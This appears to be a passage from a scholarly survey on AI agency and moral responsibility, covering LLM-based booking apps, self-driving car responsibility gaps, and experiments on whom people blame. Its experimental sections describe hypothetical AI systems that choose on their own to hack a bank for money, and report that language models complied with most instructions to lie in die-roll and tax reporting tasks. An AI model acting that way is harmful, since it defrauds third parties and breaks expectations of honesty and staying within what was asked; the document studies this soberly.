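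### A modest kind of agency

Symons and Abumusab think many philosophers require too much of a system before they will say it acts. If it must have the intentions of an adult human, they argue, we can't describe how a chatbot acts differently from the people around it, which we must do to assign responsibility. Like Dung, they treat agency as a matter of degree and kind, so a system might have a good deal of it in conversation and none elsewhere.

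Symons and Abumusab adopt three minimal conditions for agency from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues. An agent is distinct from its surroundings, is itself a source of activity, and regulates that activity by some norm. A gliding bird meets these conditions because it keeps adjusting its flight, unlike a drifting cloud. Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots also minimally meet the conditions, because a conversation has distinguishable participants and the chatbot's own constraints help shape what it produces. A chatbot called Sparrow, for instance, had 23 built-in rules for ethical conversation.

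Barandiaran himself disagrees. At the 2026 symposium, he applied the same three conditions and concluded that current AI is "intelligence without agency". For him, an agent has to keep itself going, and some outcomes have to matter to it. A bacterium that fails to swim away from poison dies, but nothing bad happens to a chatbot that breaks one of its 23 rules. The disagreement is about what it takes to have a norm. If an agent must have something at stake, today's language models are not agents, however well they plan, but if following built-in rules is enough, even a spell-checker may come close to being an agent.

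Language models that run software are better evidence for the modest view than chatbots are. Suppose the Tuesday fare sells out before the app can pay, and the model responds to the error message by searching for Wednesday flights. When it finds a cheap one, it checks that the traveller will still arrive before the wedding. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) calls language models "linguistic automata", but points out that they can take a goal in ordinary language and partly check whether the results match it. A thermostat also corrects itself, but it has only one way to warm the room and can't look for another if the boiler breaks.

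Sebo distinguishes three levels of agency. Minimal agency involves pursuing goals and adapting to the surroundings. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those and revise them in light of reasons. The booking app arguably has minimal agency, at least if an agent doesn't need to have anything at stake. Keshet's commitments belong mostly to the rational level.

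Philosophers disagree most about the intentional level. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of internal representation, but they treat whether the models have dispositions to act as a further question. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticise arguments meant to debunk the idea that these models have mental states. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions.

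If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's payment call is a meaningless string of characters. The booking site will still charge the card, because it only checks that the fields are in the right format. So whether the model has intentions doesn't affect what the traveller pays, though it may make a large difference to whether anything chose her flight.

Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in current systems, and suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term fits the booking app well. The app could have taken several routes to the goal, and would have taken a different one if it had been given a relevant reason. If a chooser doesn't need to have anything at stake, the app chose its route in the same sense that the mouse chose a side, though these abilities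 are not enough to make it blameworthy.

### Which thing would be the agent

So far, "it" has sometimes meant the model and sometimes the whole app. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers asks what the user is talking to. He leaves open whether it has a mind and speaks instead of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief. In a passage quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout.

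As Congdon explains, Chalmers considers four candidates for what a person talks to in a conversation with a language model. The first is the trained model, a set of numbers, or weights, which do nothing until a computer runs them. He also rejects a particular piece of hardware, because it serves many users at once and a single conversation can move between machines. A "virtual instance" is one running copy of a model, spread over several machines, but a company can switch models partway through a conversation without the other party seeming to disappear. Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far. He compares this to *Severance*, a television series in which one body houses two people with separate memories. He is inclined to think that identity follows the memories, for people and for AI.

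*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post about Chalmers's view, compares a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real enough for shoppers to use although no single machine contains it. The comparison may help answer the objection that a thread is too insubstantial to be an agent.

Congdon objects that threads are less unified than they look. Some models send different tokens through different sets of weights, and he expects that two separate models could alternate tokens and still produce coherent text. He concludes that a thread, if there is such a thing, lasts for only one token. But the example could equally support Chalmers. If the text stays coherent when the models change, then much of that coherence comes from the shared history, which defines a thread.

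His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a thread can continue after whoever the user was talking to seems to have gone. For example, a user can tell a friendly assistant to play a villain, or to act as a Python interpreter and output only code.

That suggests another candidate, the character the model presents. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed describing chatbots as playing roles, so that people could use words like "knows" without attributing human characteristics to the model. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further, arguing that the character plausibly has a mind because its behaviour shows stable psychological patterns that let people predict it. On this view, the underlying model has no mind and only simulates the character. This view may suit a companion chatbot that someone has talked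 to for months. It suits the Rome app less well, which may have no character beyond a cheerful greeting and writes the search for Tuesday in a format only a program will read.

The last candidate is the model together with its software, stored data and access to other programs. Perrier and Bennett argue that even this is not a normal agent. They set four conditions for identifying an agent. It must be distinguishable from its surroundings, continue from one moment to the next, and persist from one session to another, and its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other. Language models make all four conditions harder to meet because they store nothing between calls, can give different answers to the same prompt, are sensitive to wording, and receive information about the world only as tokens.

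Adding a memory helps less than one might expect, because the memory is only more text in the model's input, and the model's next output may contradict it. Two agents can also share a model and part of a memory, in which case it is unclear whether there are really two. Logs of software calls record what happened, but Perrier and Bennett think that tools don't solve the underlying problem. They concede that people vary too, but a human being persists however we describe them, and a corporation persists because the law keeps treating it as the same one. They want developers to measure how far these systems stay the same over time rather than abandon them.

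The candidates give different answers about who booked the flight, as two changes to the Rome app show:

| Candidate | If the traveller opens a new conversation | If the company switches to another model halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Same agent, which also serves every other customer | Different agent |
| Thread | New agent | Same agent, with the history carried over |
| Character | Same agent if it behaves the same way | Same agent if it behaves the same way |
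| Model with its software | Same agent, with her stored profile and card | Arguably the same agent with a new part |

Counting AIs gets harder when several models work on one task. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that what looks like one agent is often a group of running copies of several models, which makes identifying the AI that acted a practical problem for the law. Experiments can address the separate question of how people divide blame between a model and its software.

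The model together with its software is the best candidate for the agent behind the steps the traveller left open, because no model could have bought anything without the stored card. It is also the only candidate that could keep a promise. Suppose the app's last message is "I'll watch the fare and rebook you if it drops". The weights won't change, the thread may never receive another message, and the character exists only while the model is producing text. To rebook her on Thursday, the software must have stored the promise and started the model again, and the company can switch that software off.

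## The self-driving car: partner, instrument or neither

Philosophers were arguing about self-driving cars before anyone could ask an app to book a flight. A passenger gives the car a destination, and its software makes choices that can kill someone, such as which lane to use, how fast to drive and when to overtake.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) describes two crashes in 2016 to which the companies responded in opposite ways. In February, one of Google's test cars ran into a bus in California without hurting anyone, and Google admitted that "we clearly bear some responsibility". In May, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

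### Control, foresight and the gap

A third possible answer is that nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this will happen more and more often with machines that learn:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee what it would do.
2. The maker and the user of a learning machine don't have that much control.
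3. The machine is not a fitting target of blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm that such machines cause.

The first premise fits how we treat ordinary objects. If someone burns a house down with a candle, we blame that person, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. With most machines, who is responsible depends on the manual, which describes what the machine will do. By switching the machine on, the owner accepts responsibility for that behavior.

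Matthias focuses on the second premise. He imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose its route. One day it falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, and that the vehicle collected the decisive data after it landed. Better supervision is not always possible, because a person can't keep up with software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. The maker also can't remove every error in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

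This premise fits cars less well than it fits the Mars vehicle. Car makers generally train the driving software, test a version and then send it out as an update, so the car doesn't change its own rules while driving. They still can't predict what it will do in every situation. But people can be to blame for letting a machine take a step without being to blame for the step itself. Matthias concedes that the maker of a learning lift might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings, even if nobody is to blame for the half-hour it once left an executive waiting.

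Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, distinguishes paying for harm from deserving punishment for it. Payment is the easier problem, since the law can make a company pay without proof of fault, or insurance can cover the cost. But people who suffer harm also look for a wrongdoer. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the person was. He expects a "retribution gap" as robots cause more harm, because people will look for someone to punish and often find no one suitable. Robots lack the required mental capacities, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent.

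One proposal is to make company heads answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work but could also be unjust. In 1946, for example, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them.

Danaher's gap arises when people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. He admits that in such cases nobody is escaping deserved punishment. But he worries that people will pick scapegoats or lose trust in the law, and both could happen even if people were wrong to want a culprit.

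### A car under supervision

Nyholm doubts that unpredictability is enough to remove responsibility. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random can't predict what it will do, but is still to blame if it hurts somebody. He concludes that a machine would threaten human responsibility only if it acted independently, so he asks what kind of agency a self-driving car has. He distinguishes four grades by what a system can do within a limited domain, such as traffic:

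- **Basic agency** is pursuing a goal on the basis of representations of the surroundings. A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has it.
- **Principled agency** is doing this within rules, as footballers try to score without handling the ball.
- **Supervised agency** adds an authority, like a referee, who watches and can step in. (Nyholm's full name for it is "supervised and deferential" agency.)
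- **Responsible agency** requires the ability to understand criticism, and to defend one's conduct or change it for reasons.

A self-driving car has basic agency because it uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to reach a destination. It has principled agency because it keeps to traffic rules. It is also supervised, either by a person inside who can take over or by engineers who monitor its performance and update its software. But it lacks responsible agency because it can't discuss the reasons for what it did. A language model could now produce a fluent defence of a lane change, but the reasons it gave might have nothing to do with why the car changed lanes.

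Nyholm compares the car to a small child, who also has the first three grades of agency but not yet the fourth. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and makes sure she does it properly, Nyholm thinks they are doing it together, even if the child does most of the work. The car is like the child raking leaves because people set its goals. The passenger chooses the destination, such as a grocery store, and designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and traffic rules.

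Responsibility doesn't depend on who does most of the work. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, and the child holds the gun, we blame the adult. Nyholm applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. If the person in the car supervises the driving and would take over when necessary, that person is responsible. If the makers monitor the car and keep adjusting how it drives, they are mainly responsible. He accepts that there could be a real gap in responsibility if people completely lost control of a machine, or if a military robot appeared on a battlefield from nowhere.

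### Acting together, or using a dog

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that such cars are agents under supervision, but denies that they act together with anyone. Acting together requires a shared intention. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side lack one, so they are not going for a walk together.

Some theories of shared intention exclude cars from the start. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to each other, which a car can't do, and John Searle treats intentions of the form "we intend" as a basic biological phenomenon. Michael Bratman's theory is more promising for Nyholm. According to Bratman, Anna and Ben intend to go for a walk together if three conditions hold:

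1. Each intends that *they* go for a walk.
2. Each intends this to happen because of both their intentions, and through plans that fit together.
3. Both of them know all this, and know that the other knows it.

A car can do its job without meeting even the first condition. It only has to aim for an address, while the passenger aims to use it to get home. Köhler finds that even the version of Bratman's theory for groups with a leader requires the members to intend that they act together, so adding a chain of command doesn't help.

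This is a convincing objection to calling the car a partner, but it doesn't show that the car is an instrument. A taxi driver may also aim only to reach the address, but we don't treat him as his passenger's tool. The difference is that he can answer for his driving. Köhler, like Nyholm, assumes that current AI systems can't be morally responsible.

Köhler compares self-driving cars to working animals. People use dogs to guard property and horses to travel, and we already have norms for this. A trainer who sells a guard dog must train it well enough for the job and warn the buyer about the risks. The owner must not use it where it is too likely to hurt bystanders. Köhler thinks the norms for AI should be stricter, because people have more control over it than over a dog. People are equally responsible whether or not the thing they use is an agent. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine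 each have a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander, it is equally wrong to use either.

Köhler uses the same norms to answer Matthias's point about foresight. If nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, sending it into battle is reckless, and whoever sends it is to blame for the result. If a machine is reliable but still carries a small risk, and everyone has taken proper care, any harm is an accident.

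An instrument in Köhler's sense can do things that its user doesn't do. When a guard dog bites a postman, its owner may be to blame, but she didn't bite anyone. Some of Köhler's instruments therefore differ from Davidson's bat, whose operation is part of what the man swinging it does.

### A mattress in the road

Suppose a woman tells her car to take her to the supermarket. A mattress has fallen off a van into her lane. The car could brake, but it steers left around the mattress and hits a cyclist, who had been in view of its cameras for several seconds. The woman was watching the road and could have taken the wheel, but she had only about a second. No engineer had written a rule about mattresses. The company's latest update had made the car brake less often because customers found the ride jerky.

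The woman specified the supermarket, and nobody specified the swerve. Matthias would probably say that nobody is to blame for it, though the company might be to blame for selling the car without proper warnings. Nyholm would look for the responsible humans by asking five questions, which here point to different people:

| Nyholm's question | In this crash |
|---|---|
| Who was supervising the car? | The woman during the trip; the company over the longer term |
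| Who could start, stop or take over the car? | The woman |
| Whose preferences about driving style did it follow? | The company's, partly in response to other customers |
| Who was better placed to observe how it drives? | The woman on this trip; the company across all its cars |
| Who understands, at least broadly, how it works? | The company |

Nyholm writes that in such a case the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means, so the car is collaborating with both. He leaves open which of them is more responsible. He adds that ownership and people's roles matter too, but doesn't say how to weigh these factors. The problem did not arise in the same way for Google's crash, because Google was running its own test. Here, the woman wants groceries, and the engineers, whom she has never met, want a car that customers will like. They have no shared project that would make them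 jointly responsible in the way two bank robbers are.

Köhler doesn't need them to have one, because he can ask separately what each owed other people on the road. A second was too short for the woman to take over, so she is probably not to blame for failing to do so. The company knew it was trading some braking for comfort. If it didn't check how the update affected cyclists, it was careless, and the fact that nobody chose this particular swerve is no excuse. If it tested the update thoroughly and the remaining risk was very small, the crash was an accident.

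Köhler's approach handles this crash best because it helps us decide what to investigate, but it doesn't identify who swerved. We might say that the woman drove to the supermarket, but not that she steered into the cyclist, and the engineers may have been asleep at the time. By Nyholm's grades of agency, the car swerved. We can accept that without calling the car a partner or excusing anyone at the company.

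### Do gaps exist, and do they matter?

If everyone took proper care, Matthias and Köhler can agree that nobody is to blame for the swerve. They would still disagree about whether this is a responsibility gap or an ordinary accident, like a burst tyre.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does because the system is autonomous. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame because she was negligent, even though she couldn't predict or control what the vehicle would do. So gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. But careful people are usually also blameless when an ordinary machine hurts someone. Königs doesn't rule out gaps, but he asks those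 who believe in them to identify behaviour that becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

One could answer him with a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, which Königs discusses. Himmelreich says there is a gap when a system that can't be responsible does something nobody is responsible for, but a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A driver who had seen the cyclist for several seconds and steered into him anyway would be to blame. The car did the same thing, so if the company was careful, the crash fits the definition. A burst tyre doesn't fit it, because no driver would be to blame for one.

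Königs objects that we can always imagine a human driver who would be blameless, such as one who panicked. This is a problem for the current definition, but we could repair it by giving the imagined driver the same view and time to react as the car had. Himmelreich himself is among those who deny that gaps arise. According to Köhler, Himmelreich answers the worry about unpredictability much as Köhler does, and argues that this doesn't require giving up the idea that responsibility depends on control.

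Daniel Tigard rejects this idea in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He distinguishes several meanings of responsibility, including having to give reasons for an action and being open to blame or sanctions for it. The company could owe the cyclist an explanation for its update even if nobody there deserved punishment. This is a good reason not to equate responsibility with blame. But Matthias worried about holding people to account for things they couldn't control, and an explanation doesn't settle whether that would be fair.

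Königs also argues that we needn't be too concerned about gaps if they occur. Careless companies remain blameworthy on his view, so they would still have a reason to be careful. This addresses the most natural worry, that companies will take less care if nobody can be blamed. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That is mainly a point about the word "gap", because neither of Königs's two conditions requires a gap to be bad.

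Champagne's other, more substantial reply is that a truly autonomous robot's decisions have no causal link to its makers, so it makes no sense to ask them to foresee and limit the harm. But the decisions of the car with the mattress do have such a link, because the company trained the car and its update may well have made the difference between braking and swerving. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps because they can spare people the burden of choices in which every option is wrong. The swerve was not one of those choices if braking would have hurt nobody.

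Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that nobody will close the gap without taking on Google, Apple and other big companies, as well as wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". People who ignore the rules deserve blame but escape it, which is a different problem from the responsibility gap he described in 2004, where nobody deserves blame.

### Grading by the user's role

Engineers sort cars by how much they need a driver, using a scale from 0 to 5 set by SAE International, a standards body for the car industry. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no driver under certain conditions, such as within one city, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. These levels help establish who should have been watching the road, but even a driver who was watching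 may have only a second to react to an obstacle such as a mattress.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels based on the user's role. They describe one agent doing the same research task at every level, with the same model and the same software tools, to show that autonomy is something developers can choose separately from ability. In the Rome app, the levels would give the traveller different amounts of say over the refund terms:

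| Level | User's role | How the app might settle the refund terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She compares the fares herself, and the app helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The app asks what she prefers, then does the booking |
| 4 | Approver | The app picks a fare and asks her to confirm the payment |
| 5 | Observer | The app buys a ticket, and she can only watch or switch it off |

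Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent operates. They suggest testing an agent without help first, then adding more and more help from a user until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone would count as level 5. But this measures how much help the agent needs, whereas they define autonomy as how far its developers designed it to work without the user. A very capable agent designed to consult the user at every step could succeed alone and be wrongly graded level 5.

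Even a correct autonomy grade wouldn't settle who acts. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only do sums has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. If the company moves the Rome app from level 5 to level 4, the model may search for fares and pick one as before. The traveller can now reject the non-refundable ticket, which matters when we ask whether she is to blame for buying it. But if she taps "confirm" without reading, she has approved a choice she didn't make.

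Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever or whatever makes the initial request, so the user can be another AI agent. A booking agent could wait for another agent's approval before every payment and still be at level 4, even if no human knew about the trip.

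## "Generate money": experiments on whom people blame

If the Rome app buys the wrong ticket, the traveller might blame the app, the company behind it or herself. Philosophers argue about whom she ought to blame. To find out whom people actually blame, psychologists usually give different groups slightly different versions of a short invented story and compare their answers.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 50 people one such story. A man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" and says nothing about committing a crime. The AI considers various options, decides that hacking bank accounts is the best, and causes millions of dollars in losses at Zonda National Bank. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much each was to blame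 and how well each could have foreseen what happened. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each of them.

Participants gave the AI an average score of 80.4 for causality and Brown 42.2. For blame, the averages were 78.4 and 45. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales, so a high score for one didn't force a low score for the other. They disagreed widely about Brown, with a standard deviation of 33 points for causality. Of the answers explaining their ratings, 26 per cent mentioned intent or foresight, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent breaking a norm.

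### Who picked the crime

Carro and Lagnado then gave about 160 other people one of three versions of the story, which differed in how much Brown had settled himself. In every version he wanted money for a political campaign. Each cell in this table gives the average rating for causality and then for blame:

| What Brown did | What the AI did | Brown | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | Carried out the hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 |
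| Asked the AI for money | Chose to hack the bank | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 |
| Only mentioned his plans and that he needed money | Chose to seek money, and to hack the bank for it | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 |

When Brown set both the goal and the means, participants rated his causal role higher than the AI's (82 against 62.2). When he set only the goal, they rated the AI's role higher (79.5 against 50.9). Letting the AI choose the goal too did not significantly change any rating, although Carro and Lagnado had expected the ratings to shift steadily as the AI made more of the choices.

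So the participants seem to have cared mainly about who chose the unspecified step. But in this story the goal was innocent and the step was the crime. If Brown had asked the AI to ruin a business rival and left the method open, the ratings might have been quite different. The story also calls Brown "a malicious user" when he names the bank and just "a user" when he doesn't, so some of the extra blame may be for malice rather than for specifying the means.

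When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated him 20 points higher than the AI for causality, even though they thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without him (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22). So they weren't judging causality only by whether the losses would have happened anyway.

This result differs from that of an earlier experiment by Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, in which one human told another to do something harmful. People generally saw the person who carried it out as the cause, much as we say that Smith shot Clifford even though Jones got him to do it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under explicit orders as less free to refuse than Smith was. That would make the AI somewhat more like Davidson's bat, but its causality score of 62 is far higher than a bat would get.

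### The same act by a person

Another experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI told Brown to generate money and he decided on his own to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown's causality at 92.7, compared with 79.5 for the AI when it had made the same decision. They rated the AI at 27.4 for giving the vague instruction, compared with 50.9 for Brown when he had given it.

When the AI explicitly told Brown to hack the bank and he did so, he scored 84.4 and the AI scored 56.3. So participants rated the human higher whether he gave the criminal order or obeyed it. But the swapped story is much stranger than the original, because the AI wants the money for its own political campaign. Some participants may have found it hard to imagine what such a system was doing.

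People also seem to hold a human more responsible for a mistake when the human's partner is an AI, even if they don't know which of the two made it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments about a pair of colleagues who process bank loans. The pair has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants aren't told which of them was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between a human and a partner, who was either an AI system or another human. They gave the human 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined being that human.

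This result may differ from the first one about Brown, in which the AI was judged more harshly, because Brown's story states outright that the AI decided to hack the bank. If nobody knows who made a decision, people may assume that the human had more say in it. Participants did consider the AI less autonomous than a human colleague, and in one experiment this statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the human's share rose. But Nyilasy and colleagues asked about autonomy only after participants had assigned responsibility, so some answers may have justified a judgement already made.

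Other comparisons between humans and machines have had mixed results, even within research on cars. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two findings. Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blame an automated driver less than a human one when both make a mistake. Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested.

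Carro and Lagnado review other studies whose results also disagree. In a study about mental health care, participants judged humans and AI systems about equally. In a study about farming, participants blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. In a moral dilemma, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

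The results also depend on what participants are asked. In an experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated an AI's response to a dilemma as less moral than a human's (53.1 against 61.7), but their ratings of wrongness and permissibility did not differ significantly. Such results don't justify a general conclusion that people blame machines more than humans, or less.

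### A company behind the AI, and parts inside it

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado extended Brown's story to include the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown asks only for money, the developer did not run adequate security tests, which could have revealed the problem. Brown also goes grocery shopping while the AI is working, although the developer expects users to supervise it.

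A further experiment left the developer out again and described the AI as two parts. One was a language model that turned Brown's request into steps, and the other was an "agentic tool" that obtained the passwords and moved the money. This table compares the versions in which Brown makes the same vague request, again with causality first and blame second:

| How the story describes the system | Brown | AI | Developer |
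|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not mentioned |
| One AI from a careless developer | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| A language model and an agentic tool | 25 / 28 | Model 69 / 70; tool 78 / 79 | Not mentioned |

These figures come from the tables in Carro and Lagnado's paper, because the text sometimes contradicts them. The results paragraph for the developer experiment is a copy of the one for the two-part experiment. The discussion describes the AI as "significantly more blameworthy", although the table shows that participants blamed the developer most.

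Brown's scores fell when the story added the developer, even though it also gave Brown a new fault, leaving the AI unsupervised. The AI's scores didn't fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human affects only how people judge the other humans, but the evidence for this is weak. Brown's causality score fell by about 13 points and the AI's by about 6, and they found no significant difference between the two effects for causality or blame. The experiment supports the claim that people blame a careless developer a great deal, but it is uncertain whether all of that blame is shifted from the user.

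In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer knows from testing that the AI can find ways to attack banks, and releases it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants still blamed Brown more than the developer (88 versus 78). But they thought the developer was better able to foresee the theft, perhaps because Brown couldn't know whether his order would work.

Describing the AI as two parts had an even larger effect on Brown's causality score, which halved although he had typed the same three words. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parts they are told about. The text of the paper also gives a fall in the AI's score from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the score for the language model alone. The average for the two parts is about 73.5.

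Participants rated the agentic tool somewhat higher than the model on both causality and blame. In the story, the tool works "autonomously", whereas the ordinary program in the Rome app makes a payment only when the model produces a payment call. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would also blame such a program more than the model that planned the purchase.

### How people describe the machine

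Participants who read the story about Brown are told that the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision "autonomously". That wording may itself influence whom they blame. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this effect with stories based on the sale of the portrait *Edmond de Belamy*.

The auction house Christie's sold the portrait for $432,500 in 2018. The Paris art collective Obvious had produced it with an image-generating program, apparently by lightly changing code that a young artist, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Obvious, which kept all the money, told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art".

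In the experiment, one group read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and another read about the AI as if it were an artist. Participants then rated everyone's responsibility and divided $400,000 among the humans. In some versions of the story, the money was a prize, and in others it was a fine for breaking copyright law.

When the story described the AI as an agent, participants gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the artist. They also gave more responsibility, and more of the money, to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. The artist still came first overall, ahead of the curator who had selected the picture. Describing an AI as an agent can therefore move credit or blame from the person using the system to the person who built it.

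Epstein and colleagues point out that their "agent" version both made the AI behave more independently and described it in more human terms, so they can't say which change mattered. Brown's AI behaved independently but had no name or personality.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) focused on the effect of describing an AI in human terms. In one experiment, participants read about a video company's AI that showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old girl. Some were told that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and was "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". The others read about an AI without a name or these qualities. Both groups divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the team managing it, the programmer, the company and the government.

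Tony received 10.2 per cent of the blame, compared with 5.8 per cent for the AI without a name. The company's share was 23.2 per cent with Tony and 29.5 per cent with the unnamed AI. This is limited evidence that companies may escape some blame by giving their products a personality. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and only because Joo used tests that looked for a change in one direction. The shares also had to add up to 100 per cent, so any increase for Tony had to reduce someone else's share.

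In another of Joo's experiments, participants rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Describing the AI as a tall 30-year-old with a dog and a favourite film raised its average score from 2.36 to 3.03, but the company's score didn't fall. If anything, it was slightly higher.

The answer format also makes the sizes of these effects hard to compare. Even Tony received only about a tenth of a fixed total of responsibility, whereas the AI that robbed the bank was rated on its own scale and scored 74 out of 100 for blame. Tony's story also included a human team that made the final decision on whether videos were safe for children.

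### Leaving the lie to the machine

Participants blamed Brown much less when he asked vaguely than when he named the crime. If people expect this, they might ask vaguely on purpose. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask for when they can profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one.

They had 597 people watch ten die rolls on a screen and arrange for someone or something to report the results. Participants earned one cent for each point reported, so honest reports paid 35 cents and ten sixes paid 60. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had to delegate the task to a simple program in one of three ways:

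| How the numbers got reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entered each number | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate; about half did. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid calling it a lie, while someone who writes a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that it is one. The drop from 95 to 75 per cent with explicit rules surprised the researchers, since those participants had to spell out the lie.

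The 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect of vagueness. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they relabelled the two ends of the dial, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. But they kept the intermediate settings in both checks, and those settings may have attracted people who wanted a compromise.

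Even so, a participant who chose "maximize profit" left little open, because the only way to earn more than 35 cents was to report false numbers. A request for a cheap flight to Rome leaves more open, because there are many ways to get there cheaply and the traveller might object to some of them. Someone who sets a goal knowing that it can be reached only by lying has asked for a lie, and seems no less to blame than someone who wrote the rule.

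People usually give instructions to AI agents in ordinary language, not with a dial. In a third study, 390 people typed instructions for a human and for a chatbot. They reported that they had intended about 25 per cent of the instructions to ask for cheating, which is close to the result for explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a similar study about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income, slightly less than the 85 per cent they intended humans to declare.

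The bigger difference was in how often the helpers complied. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they could earn a bonus for doing what the other person wanted. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Adding a message that forbade false reports made the models more honest, especially when it came at the end of the user's instruction.

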